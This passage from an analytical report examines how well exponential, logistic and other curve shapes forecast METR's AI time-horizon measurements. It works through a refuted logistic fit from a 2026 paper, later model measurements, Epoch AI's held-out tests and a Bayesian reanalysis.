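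Epidemic models give the most systematic results. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, simulated 500 outbreaks for each setting they tested and fitted growth models to progressively longer stretches of each. In their generalized logistic model, the final size of the outbreak was the hardest parameter to estimate. With noisier data, uncertainty about the final size could increase as the outbreak began to slow. That uncertainty fell sharply once the data included some time after the peak in new cases, which is the inflection point of the total case count. A forecaster who has just noticed growth slowing may therefore be less able to estimate the ceiling than before.

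The best time to collect data depends on which parameters are being estimated. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) compares sets of observations from different stages of logistic growth. Observations from the early and middle stages gave better estimates of the growth rate and starting value than the same number spread over all three stages. But when the ceiling also had to be estimated, observations from the early and middle stages alone left an extremely wide range of possible values.

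Sandberg and colleagues also collected real-world forecasts that failed. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, while production kept growing. A logistic forecast published in July 2020 predicted that the COVID-19 pandemic would peak in late October at a cumulative 14.12 million infections. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times higher. These examples were selected, so they can't give a failure rate, but as in the simulations, the forecasts tended to put the inflection point too early and the ceiling too low.

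### Limits that leave no early trace

The shortfall rule assumes a logistic curve, on which the slowdown starts immediately and strengthens in proportion to y. Other S-curves slow down differently. Armstrong argues in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* that the deeper problem is working out the form of the damping (the factor that reduces growth as the ceiling approaches) from data in which it has barely begun to take effect.

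On a logistic curve, the damping factor is 1 - y/K. Sandberg and colleagues consider a curve whose factor stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling K, then falls in a straight line to zero. The curve is a perfect exponential up to that point, and its inflection point comes as soon as it starts to slow, so the earlier data give no warning. Curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the lowest one starts to slow, and even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before then could not tell them apart.

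This can happen whenever the early growth comes from a different source than the later growth. In another of their simulations, 10% of the population differed from the other 90% in immunity and incubation period. Two outbreaks with very different values for these traits had identical case counts for 18 days and then diverged widely. Similarly, the first buyers of a new technology may differ so much from everyone else that their purchases can't be used to estimate the size of the eventual market.

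Some S-curves are easier to detect early than the logistic curve. On a Gompertz curve, another common type, the percentage growth rate is proportional to log(K/y), so it halves as y rises from 1% to 10% of the ceiling K. On a logistic curve, it falls by only 9% over the same range. The time horizon has grown at a steady or rising rate for nearly fifteen doublings, which is strong evidence against a Gompertz curve with a nearby ceiling but no evidence against a limit that slows growth only late in the curve.

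### Why METR does not fit a logistic curve

METR's warning about wildly different ceilings follows from the derivation above. A logistic curve has three parameters to estimate, one more than an exponential. METR's original trend included only 12 frontier models, and the exponential already explained at least 96% of the variation in their log horizons, so a third parameter would mostly have fit noise.

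METR also calls a logistic curve a poor fit because growth has not slowed, but a logistic curve with a high ceiling can fit the data just as well as an exponential. The absence of visible slowing therefore rules out only low ceilings. By the shortfall rule, an observer would expect to see no slowing even when an inflection point was less than a year away.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's task results, finds that four shapes for the growth of ability fit the data about equally well: a straight line (which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon), two shapes that allow acceleration, and one that levels off. The straight line puts the 50% horizon at one month of work in September 2028, on average, and the quadratic curve puts it there in November 2027. The curve that levels off almost never reaches a one-month horizon.

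Using an exponential does little harm over short periods. In the time an exponential takes to double, a logistic curve at 10% of its ceiling grows by a factor of 1.8, and one at 25% grows by a factor of 1.6. The difference becomes serious for forecasts several doublings ahead, where METR's trend line assumes that no ceiling is close, an assumption that cannot be tested with the data.

### What does help

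It helps most to know the ceiling, K, from a source other than the curve. The equation for the height of the line then has only one unknown left, the inflection date t0. On a logistic curve, the exponential E reaches K at exactly t0, so the forecaster can extend the straight line on the logarithmic chart until it meets the ceiling and read off the date. For other S-curves, Armstrong suggests starting from the same extended exponential and estimating how far behind it the real turning point will be.

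Suppose the time horizon is now 16 hours and its ceiling is 1,000 hours. The line has to cover six doublings, which takes about 21 months at 3.6 months each. If the true ceiling is twice as high, the inflection point comes only 3.6 months later, so a rough estimate of the ceiling is enough. The growth rate is then the larger source of uncertainty. METR's January interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, so six doublings could take between 21 and 32 months. That 11-month range is about as large as the shift in the date from an eightfold error in the ceiling.

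Epidemiologists can sometimes supply a ceiling, since no disease can infect more people than the population contains. If each infected person initially infects R others and people mix at random, an epidemic reaches herd immunity after infecting a share 1 - 1/R of the population, or two thirds when R is 3. But R is very uncertain early in a new epidemic, when a forecast would be most useful. It is also not enough to know that a limit exists. Oil forecasters were right that the amount of oil in the ground is finite, but they could not work out the level or date of the peak from that. The time horizon is even harder to forecast because it has no built-in maximum and there is no agreed estimate of where it would stop.

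Forecasters who have no independent estimate of the ceiling can at least report how uncertain they are about it. Because an estimated ceiling can be wrong by a large factor, they should express its interval as a ratio. Karami and colleagues propose an index equal to the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound, so a value of 1 means a tenfold range. They warn that a narrow interval can still be wrong, since in their simulations intervals from short or noisy records often missed the true value, including some that looked precise. Forecasters should also give ceilings and dates in pairs ("100 hours and next spring, or 1,000 hours and the spring after"), because separate ranges hide the link between them.

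Sandberg and colleagues advise usually treating a ceiling fitted to data from before the inflection point as a lower bound. They make an exception for processes in which damping is strong from the start, where the estimate may be too high. Modis corrects for underestimation by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent points more weight. The correction adds no information, and one of his forecasts made this way, for the number of American Nobel laureates, was still 18% too low ten years later.

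Modis also estimates that if the data cover about half of the fitted curve and each point is accurate to about 10%, the error in the ceiling is only about 20% at 95% confidence. But METR's errors are far larger than 10%, and the share of the curve covered depends on the ceiling, which is unknown. If the fitted ceiling is too low, the data can appear to cover half the curve when they cover a tenth. An early COVID-19 paper's rule that predictions become reliable once a quantity passes a third of its ceiling has the same problem. Sandberg and colleagues note that the paper's own ceilings were much too low.

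Data from after the inflection point remove most of these problems, and if growth is fast, those data would arrive soon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a logistic time horizon would reach three quarters of its ceiling about six months after the inflection point. It would then be two doublings below the old exponential, a gap as wide as METR's whole interval for Claude Opus 4.5. Forecasters could recognize the inflection point within about half a year of passing it, as long as the tests could still measure the newest models. Cook's results suggest that estimating the ceiling precisely would take longer.

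## An inflection point fitted to AI data, and what followed

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted S-curves to METR's time horizons and found an inflection point that had already passed. Their paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, gave dates for the slowdown, and within three months METR had published measurements that could be used to check those dates.

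### The case for a plateau

METR compared its exponential trend with linear and hyperbolic growth in some detail. It discussed a logistic curve only briefly, setting it aside because the fitted inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues repeated the fit with newer AI models and got one in the past.

The data at the time looked like the middle of an S-curve. On METR's original tasks, the horizon was 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 94 for o3 in April, 109 for Grok 4 in July, 138 for GPT-5 in August and 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The average gain was about 13 minutes a month, with no clear sign that monthly gains were growing. An exponential with a doubling time of five and a half months also passes through the first and last points, and the confidence intervals for the models in between are wide enough to fit either shape.

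The three researchers also had a causal argument. Technologies tend to improve very quickly just after their introduction and more slowly later. They argued that base models (models without special training in reasoning) improved exponentially until about 2023 because developers kept adding data and making the models larger, which then became too expensive. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, opened up a new source of gains in September 2024. If they are right, what looks like one smooth exponential is two successive S-curves, and growth will stop unless a third technology arrives. Extending METR's trend therefore assumes that breakthroughs will keep coming, which is reasonable given the past decade but not guaranteed.

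They presented this only as a competing hypothesis, described continued exponential growth as plausible, and wrote that the data alone could not rule out either. Their stated goal was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", since people were already using such forecasts to make policy and choose careers.

### One logistic curve and its ceiling

The simpler of Ge and colleagues' two models is the ordinary logistic curve, with the time horizon h in place of y. They fitted it to the 15 AI models that METR had labeled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They chose the ceiling K, early growth rate r and inflection date t0 that minimized the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimizes the squared error in the horizon's logarithm. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025.

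An inflection point on 6 June 2025 implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. The horizon was 94 minutes in mid-April and 109 minutes in early July, so it was about 103 minutes on 6 June. That puts the ceiling at about 206 minutes, or roughly three and a half hours. The best model in the data was already within about half an hour of that ceiling.

The fit measures errors in minutes, so it depends almost entirely on the last year or so of models. If the curve is 10% too high for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it misses by 17 minutes, which adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors. If it is ten times too high for GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, it misses by 18 seconds, which adds less than 0.1.

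METR's January 2026 comparison lists original horizons for eight of the 15 models, from GPT-4 onward. Fitting the same formula to those eight gives nearly the same curve, with an inflection point in June 2025, a ceiling near 210 minutes and an early doubling time of about two and a half months. Extended backward, this curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about ten seconds, but METR measured more than five minutes. It gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second.

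A curve's fit to tasks that take seconds or minutes matters even if only tasks that take hours affect the job market. The early growth rate is the one parameter that early data can reliably estimate, and METR's data since 2019 put the doubling time at about seven months. The fitted curve has a ceiling because it does not match that growth rate.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

The second model follows the causal argument more closely. With slightly simplified symbols, it is:

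h = c · B(t) · (1 + g · R(t))

B is base ability and R is reasoning ability. Each follows its own logistic curve from 0 to 1. For models without reasoning training, the bracket equals 1. The constant g sets how much reasoning can add. If g were 99, for example, fully developed reasoning would multiply the horizon by 100. Ge and colleagues multiplied the two abilities because reasoning greatly improves a strong base model but is of little use without one.

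They fitted this model to METR's records of successes and failures on individual tasks. Base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, about ten weeks after the release of o1-preview. They projected that reasoning ability would reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

This forecast is much less pessimistic than the single logistic curve. A horizon that starts at 173 minutes in November 2025 and doubles every seven months, as in METR's long-run trend, reaches about six hours by early July 2026. The single curve can never exceed three and a half hours. The paper contains two incompatible forecasts for the middle of 2026, and summarizing it only as predicting a "plateau" obscures the difference.

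The two-part model also implies a rough ceiling on the horizon. On 6 June 2026, R is one half, so later growth in reasoning can at most double the horizon. METR's long-run trend would put the horizon at about 5.6 hours on that date. If base ability had nearly stopped growing by then, the ceiling would be about 11 hours.

### Why the errors cannot be ranked

Ge and colleagues also tried two variants of the two-part model, one in which both abilities grow exponentially and one in which they follow splines, flexible curves made of joined polynomial pieces. The table gives the mean squared error of each of the five curves and, in the last column, its square root, which is a typical error in minutes.

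| Curve | Parameters for the trend | What the fit optimized | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 3 | Horizons | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, logistic | 6 | Task results | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 2 | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, splines | 14 | Task results | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponential | 6 | Task results | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

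The single logistic curve has less than a tenth of the error of METR's exponential, but the researchers call the comparison unfair. The single logistic is the only curve in the table that was fitted by minimizing the error measure reported there. METR's fit minimized, roughly, percentage errors, and the two-part models were fitted to predict which tasks each AI system would solve. The curves also have different numbers of parameters, and all the errors come from the same data that the researchers used for fitting. The researchers acknowledge each of these problems.

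The last row shows how much the choice of target matters. The two-part exponential model's error is more than eight times that of METR's exponential, which is the special case of the model where g is zero. If both fits had minimized the error in the table, the two-part model could not have done worse.

Comparing the logistic and exponential versions of the two-part model is fairer, because both have six parameters and use the same fitting method. The logistic version scored far better, which is the best statistical evidence in the paper for a slowdown, though the score still depends mostly on a handful of models from 2025.

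### A theorem about products of S-curves

The paper includes a proof that multiplying several S-curves together gives growth followed by a plateau. The theorem simplifies the two-part model. It takes k logistic curves with the same growth rate and inflection points at equal intervals α, where α is at least 2, and multiplies them:

f(x) = σ(x - α) · σ(x - 2α) · ... · σ(x - kα)

Here x is time and σ is the standard logistic function. The result has three stages:

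- Up to x = 0, before any of the inflection points, f grows like e^(kx). It stays within a factor of five of an exact exponential.
- From x = 0 to the last inflection point at x = kα, f is roughly e^(-(α/2)(k - x/α)²).
- After the last inflection point, f lies between 1/4 and its maximum of 1.

Ge and colleagues at one point call the middle stage "squared exponential growth", but the minus sign in the exponent means that percentage growth slows during this stage. The percentage growth rate of f is the slope of its logarithm, which here is about k - x/α and falls steadily from k to zero.

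The same conclusion holds exactly at every stage. The growth rate of a single factor σ(x - iα) is 1 - σ(x - iα), which always falls as x increases. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so the growth rate of f is a sum of falling terms and falls too. On a logarithmic chart, f bends downward throughout. For example, with two components and an initial doubling time of four months, the doubling time would rise to about eight months once the first component had leveled off, and growth would stop once the second had too.

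In METR's record, by contrast, growth sped up around 2024, when base ability levels off in the fitted model. Such a speed-up cannot occur under the theorem's assumption that every component grows at full speed from the start, including reasoning in the years before anyone had trained a model to do it.

The fitted model avoids this problem through the "1 +" in its bracket. While g · R is much smaller than 1, the bracket stays close to 1 and reasoning contributes almost no growth. If reasoning ability has an early growth rate of θ, its contribution to the growth rate of the horizon is:

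θ · (1 - R) · gR / (1 + gR)

The table works this out for g = 99.

| Reasoning ability R | Horizon multiplied by | Contribution to the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 9% of θ |
| 1% | 2.0 | 49% of θ |
| 10% | 10.9 | 82% of θ |
| 50% | 50.5 | 49% of θ |
| 90% | 90.1 | 10% of θ |

The contribution rises and then falls, so the total growth rate can increase for a while even as base ability slows. There is also a one-time jump when developers first switch from non-reasoning to reasoning models. The fitted model can therefore account for the 2024 speed-up, but the theorem concerns a different formula and so does not support that explanation.

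The theorem also gives no reason to think that a plateau is near. If a fixed number of factors each have a ceiling, their product must have one too. Ge and colleagues write that a plateau is "baked into" their model unless significant breakthroughs happen, and they leave the likelihood of another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning to people who know the field better. The horizon could follow an exponential trend for as long as new components arrived at similar intervals and each multiplied it by a similar factor.

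### What METR measured next

The newest model in the paper's table is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its public chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks. *How to game the METR plot* gives the 95% interval as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The table in this report compares Opus 4.5 with two later models.

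| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Relative to a ceiling of 3.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.4 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | at least 4.6 times |

The figures for Opus 4.6 are those Cotra reported on 5 March, two days after METR corrected a mistake in its estimates. The interval for Mythos Preview is from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

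Opus 4.5 alone did not refute the ceiling, since its true horizon could have been under two hours. But when it is added to the eight models used above, a low ceiling no longer fits best. A curve with a ceiling of 1,000 minutes and an inflection point around June 2026 fits almost exactly as well as one with no ceiling, and both have less than half the squared error of the curve with a ceiling near 210 minutes. One noisy measurement was enough to move the inflection point from the past into the future, which is expected because such fits are unstable before the inflection point.

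Opus 4.6 was released fifteen days after the paper's date, and the lower bound of its time horizon is above three and a half hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which complicates the comparison. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, which put a model from the original fit slightly above the fitted ceiling. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% gives about 5.3 hours, roughly the lower bound for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's lower bound of 8.5 hours is well above that. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but this affects only how far the model exceeded the old ceiling.

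The single logistic curve therefore had the wrong ceiling and the wrong inflection date. It is now a standard example of claiming too early that a trend is leveling off, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts it first in its list of such examples.

METR's long-run exponential did little better than the logistic curve over the same months. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and doubling every seven months, it gives 3.7 hours for early February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. The logistic curve gives about 3.1 hours. Both were too low by a factor of three or more. Cotra, who had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, wrote in March that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. A shorter doubling time can correct this kind of error in an exponential, but a curve with a ceiling of three and a half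 hours can never reach a 12-hour horizon.

The two-part model stayed consistent with the data for longer. Its implied ceiling of about 11 hours lies inside the intervals for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so those measurements count against it but don't rule it out. The model predicted that the horizon would fall below METR's trend in the second half of 2026, which made that period the real test. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly, and Newsroom America describes the updated trend as still exponential on tasks whose results a computer can check. Press reports put the horizon of recent models at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon is more than three times the implied ceiling and about four times what a seven-month doubling time would have produced, so in 2026 it rose above METR's old trend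 rather than falling below it.

That comparison is looser than the earlier ones, because METR had changed its tasks again and estimated most of the human times. The ceiling of 11 hours is also approximate. Still, only a large error could make a plateau look like growth this fast.

### The conference version

A later version of the paper appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, under the title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The new title replaced the question in the February title with a flat denial and dropped the subtitle "A Competing Hypothesis." The February version had already used the new wording at the top of its pages.

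The abstract makes the same argument. It still reports a past inflection point, found by fitting a sigmoid to METR's "current data", and still disclaims any rigorous forecast. The main addition is a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts and for better academic discussion of them. By the summer of 2026, METR's current data included Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so the claim about the inflection point was out of date. The title also goes further than the disclaimer allows, because showing that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile does not show that growth is not exponential.

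### What the failed forecast leaves open

The measurements refute a ceiling of three and a half hours and an inflection point in June 2025. They provide little evidence for or against a much higher ceiling, and even with one, the inflection point may not be far off. If the horizon was 1.7 hours in June 2025 and doubled every four months at first, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 109 hours, about 30 times the fitted one, would reach its inflection point in June 2027, only two years after the fitted date.

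The idea of successive technologies could also still be right. Base ability and reasoning ability may each follow an S-curve, with reasoning having had much more room to grow than the 2025 data suggested. Newer techniques may have added further curves since then. Testing this would require measuring each component independently of the horizon data. Otherwise, one could fit any continued growth after the fact by raising the ceiling on reasoning or adding another component.

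Statistical reanalysis does not rule out a plateau either. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an ability curve that levels off did about as well as the alternatives. The analysis concludes that "your priors rule here", meaning that a forecaster's beliefs before seeing the data decide the answer. The most useful part of the Pennsylvania paper may be its attempt to base those beliefs on how AI systems improve.

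Others have used similar reasoning to reach a milder forecast. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but will no longer be able to once it is a large part. On that view, the trend would break downward to a slower exponential rate, which does not imply a ceiling.

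## Testing rival curve shapes on later data

The logistic curve that put the inflection point in June 2025 had the smallest error of the five curves in its paper, but new measurements refuted it within months. It is fairer to fit each curve only to early data and score it on later data.

### Why the best fit to the past can forecast badly

A curve with more parameters can follow both the trend and the noise in the data. The quadratic y = a + bt + ct² becomes a straight line when c is zero, so the best quadratic never fits past data worse than the best line. It nearly always fits slightly better, even if the true trend is straight.

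Suppose a time horizon doubles every four months, going from 1 hour to 16 hours, and five noisy measurements along the way give 1, 2.5, 3.5, 8.6 and 20 hours. On a logarithmic scale, the best-fitting quadratic has a 15% smaller squared error than the best-fitting line. Eight months after the last measurement, the true horizon is 64 hours. The line forecasts 78 hours and the quadratic forecasts 118. The quadratic's forecast is worse because the curve bends upward to fit the last measurement, which was too high.

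A held-out test detects overfitting. The analyst fits every candidate curve to the data up to some date and records how far each curve's predictions are from the results of models released over the next few months. The analyst then adds one more model to the fitting data, refits the curves and repeats until the data run out. The best curve is the one with the smallest average error. Extra parameters reduce that error only if they capture a pattern that continues in the later data.

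It also matters which data the analyst holds out. In a March research note, METR (2026) compared about a dozen ways of relating success to task length by hiding one family of similar tasks at a time. The best predictor was a logistic curve with a single slope for all AI models, although giving each model its own slope always fits the visible results at least as well. A more flexible curve fitted by Nguyen and Fithian did better still, so flexibility does not always hurt prediction. They suspect that METR's flexible curves failed because METR fitted a separate one for each AI model. But because the hidden tasks are surrounded by similar visible ones, these tests provide little evidence about how a trend continues past its last point, which only later models can test.

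### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI used an expanding-window test of this kind to compare eight curves on four measures: its own capabilities index (the ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

| Curve | Formula | Can growth slow? | Can it level off at a ceiling? |
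|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | No | No |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | a + bt for each group | Yes, if the second line is flatter | No |
| Line with at most one bend | a + bt, with one change of slope | Yes | No |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c · ln t), c ≥ 0 | No | No |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | No | No |
| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, p > 1 | No | No |
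| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct), c > 0 | No | No |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t0 - t) | No, it reaches infinity at t0 | No |

Because the time horizon enters as a logarithm, the exponential curve means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

Epoch AI calculated errors for the next model and for all models within three, six, nine and twelve months. It chose the six-month error as its main score in advance, which kept it from picking whichever period favored a particular curve. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by keeping only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from three large developers, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

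The pair of separate lines did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep as the other. This is strong evidence of a trend break, but not of superexponential growth, because each line has a constant slope. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

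The test has two weaknesses. The first forecasts for the ECI start from June 2024, which leaves fewer than four separate six-month periods before the report came out. Overlapping windows produce many more scores but reuse the same few months. The list of candidates also benefited from hindsight, because nobody forecasting in early 2024 would have included a separate line for reasoning models, which did not exist yet. Epoch AI therefore found the best description of the break, but a forecaster could not have used that description to predict it.

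WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's format may explain this, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not targeted those conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break in the trend. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the speed-up was not general.

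Epoch AI's study did not test for a plateau, because none of its eight candidate curves levels off. Two of them allow for a slowdown, but the other six continue in a straight line at the slowest. If progress on WeirdML were already bending towards a ceiling, the single straight line might still have come closest of the eight.

Adding a logistic curve like those in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* would have helped only partly. Suppose the horizon is at 10% of its ceiling, its early doubling time is 3.6 months, and the analyst knows the right logistic curve. That curve's six-month forecast is only 18% below the exponential one. If the horizon is at 25% of its ceiling, the forecast is 35% below. A six-month test can show that a curve's ceiling is much too low, but a curve with the correct ceiling will score little better than an exponential until the inflection point is close.

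Data from after April 2026 further test the winning pair of lines, which implies a constant pace for reasoning models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the pace of progress doubled in METR's assessment of Anthropic, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The interval excludes an unchanged pace, which suggests a second upward break, at least at one company and on that company's own index.

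### Four shapes that share a past

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) reanalyzed METR's data with Bayesian methods and found that four curve shapes fit about equally well. Moss gave each AI model an ability score and each task its own difficulty, then let average ability follow each shape in turn. The data included models up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The table gives the average date at which each shape reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals for the 125-year dates.

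| Shape of ability over time | One month | 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Levels off | Almost never | Almost never | – |

The 125-year threshold comes from forecasts by the AI Futures Project, where it marks an AI that could take over programming. Reaching it from the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would take more than fifteen doublings, about as many as in the whole record since GPT-2. The straight line and the quadratic give dates ten months apart for a horizon of one month of work, and 31 months apart for a horizon of 125 years. The choice between these two shapes therefore matters little for plans covering the next year or two, but a lot for forecasts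 of the 2030s.

Moss compared the shapes with a leave-one-out score, which measures how well a curve predicts each result from all the others. The scores differed by at most about six points, too little to show that any shape was best. But each left-out result has neighbors from both earlier and later AI models, so shapes that fit past results similarly get similar scores even if their forecasts differ widely. Moss's finding is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's, which came from scoring forecasts of later models. The pair of lines that scored best in Epoch AI's test was also not among Moss's four shapes.

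Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data barely shifted the estimated date from the initial assumption. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly argues from theory that, without strong assumptions about the curve's formula, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. The "almost never" for the curve that levels off also calls for caution. Early data cannot determine the ceiling, so much of the estimate must come from the model's initial assumptions, and Moss did not check how sensitive the results were to them.

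Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the reanalysis left out data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa expected most of the shapes to fit the earlier trend badly, and guessed that a straight line or a power law that bends slightly upward would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four shapes to the combined data. The scores moved even closer together, to a spread of about three points, so the older data did not separate the shapes as Kwa had expected. They did reveal a kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve followed well. Moss still prefers the shorter series, because growth before the kink may be weak evidence about growth since.

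The kink suggests a fifth shape, a line with one bend, which Moss had wanted to try but skipped because of computing time. Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, fitted it in a comment on the post and put the bend in early 2024, with the slope rising more than sevenfold, from 0.41 to 3.14. Despite that large change, the bent line received only 64% of the weight in the blend of bent and straight lines that best predicted left-out results, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

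Epoch AI's explanation could still be right even though an early 2024 bend comes at least half a year before the first reasoning models. A line with a bend cannot jump, so if reasoning models brought a sudden gain as well as faster growth, the line has to steepen early to reach the higher level in time. Epoch AI's separate lines allow for a jump, so they are the better guide to the date.

### How long a slowdown would stay hidden

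Suppose the time horizon is 40 hours, about one working week, and its doubling time lengthens overnight from 3.6 to 7.2 months. This would return growth to roughly METR's original trend. After t months, the horizon falls short of the old trend by a factor of:

2^(t/3.6) / 2^(t/7.2) = 2^(t/7.2)

The last column of the table gives the chance that a standard statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the change. The calculation assumes one frontier model every two months, with independent measurement errors of up to a factor of two either way. It also assumes that the forecaster knows which date to test and has estimated the old trend from eleven earlier models, the number of record-setting models in METR's January revision.

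| Months since the slowdown | Old trend | Actual horizon | Shortfall | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 hours | 59 hours | 1.5 times | 15% |
| 6 | 127 hours | 71 hours | 1.8 times | 28% |
| 8 | 187 hours | 86 hours | 2.2 times | 44% |
| 10 | 274 hours | 105 hours | 2.6 times | 60% |
| 12 | 403 hours | 127 hours | 3.2 times | 74% |
| 14 | 593 hours | 154 hours | 3.8 times | 84% |

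A forecaster would probably miss the slowdown at six months and have roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting it at twelve. During that year, every new model would still set a record, and the horizon would more than triple.

The delay depends on how much growth slows. If the old doubling time was D months and the growth rate falls by a fraction s, the shortfall below the old trend reaches a factor of two after D/s months. With D at 3.6, that takes 3.6 months if growth stops, 7.2 months if the growth rate halves and 14.4 months if it falls by a quarter.

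METR's error bars also usually extend a factor of two in each direction, though comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because their results are correlated. Choices in the analysis can produce gaps of similar size. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7. That gap is as large as the one that would open after five months if growth halved. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, but this matters little to a forecaster who uses one method throughout.

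Two consecutive releases provide almost no evidence about which curve is right. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In that time, the horizon would grow 1.6-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months and 1.3-fold if it doubled every 7.2 months. The estimated horizon rose more than twofold, from 5.3 hours to about 12, so ordinary variation between models can be larger than the difference between the two predictions.

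The upward break of 2024 can be used to check these delays, because halving the doubling time changes the slope by the same amount as doubling it. In August 2025, eleven months after the first reasoning models, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. But Greenblatt noted that a one-time jump with o3, followed by growth near the old rate, would also explain the data. Epoch AI's stronger evidence came nineteen months after the first reasoning models.

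Gaps in measurement add to the delay. On METR's chart, new records between April 2025 and May 2026 arrived about two weeks to three and a half months apart, and each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Nguyen and Fithian note that the chart then ended with Claude Mythos Preview in May. METR's next update on the trend came on 20 November. If growth had halved in early May, the horizon would have been below trend by a factor of 1.9 by then. METR had also changed its tasks, which can hide much of such a gap, since the January change alone moved GPT-5's horizon by a factor of 1.55. In the title of the November update, Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

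### What to record in advance

Greenblatt's 2025 post also forecast that the horizon would double around every 170 days over the next two years or so, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. At that pace, the horizon would be about 16 hours by late November 2026 if we start from GPT-5's original horizon of 138 minutes, or 24 hours if we start from METR's revised figure of 214 minutes. If recent models are at 40 hours, the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.6 using the original figure, which is outside METR's usual error bars, or 1.7 using the revised one, which is within them. A forecast therefore needs to specify a starting value and a set of tasks as well as a doubling time.

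A range also makes a forecast easier to judge. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. A horizon of one working week would be at the top of that range, so the forecast would be low but not wildly wrong.

The table shows what a forecaster could write down now to test for a slowdown over the next year. The dates and values are examples.

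| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure and tasks | METR's 50% time horizon on the November 2026 tasks |
| Starting value | 40 hours in December 2026 |
| Expected trend | Doubling every 3.6 months: 127 hours in June 2027, 403 in December 2027 |
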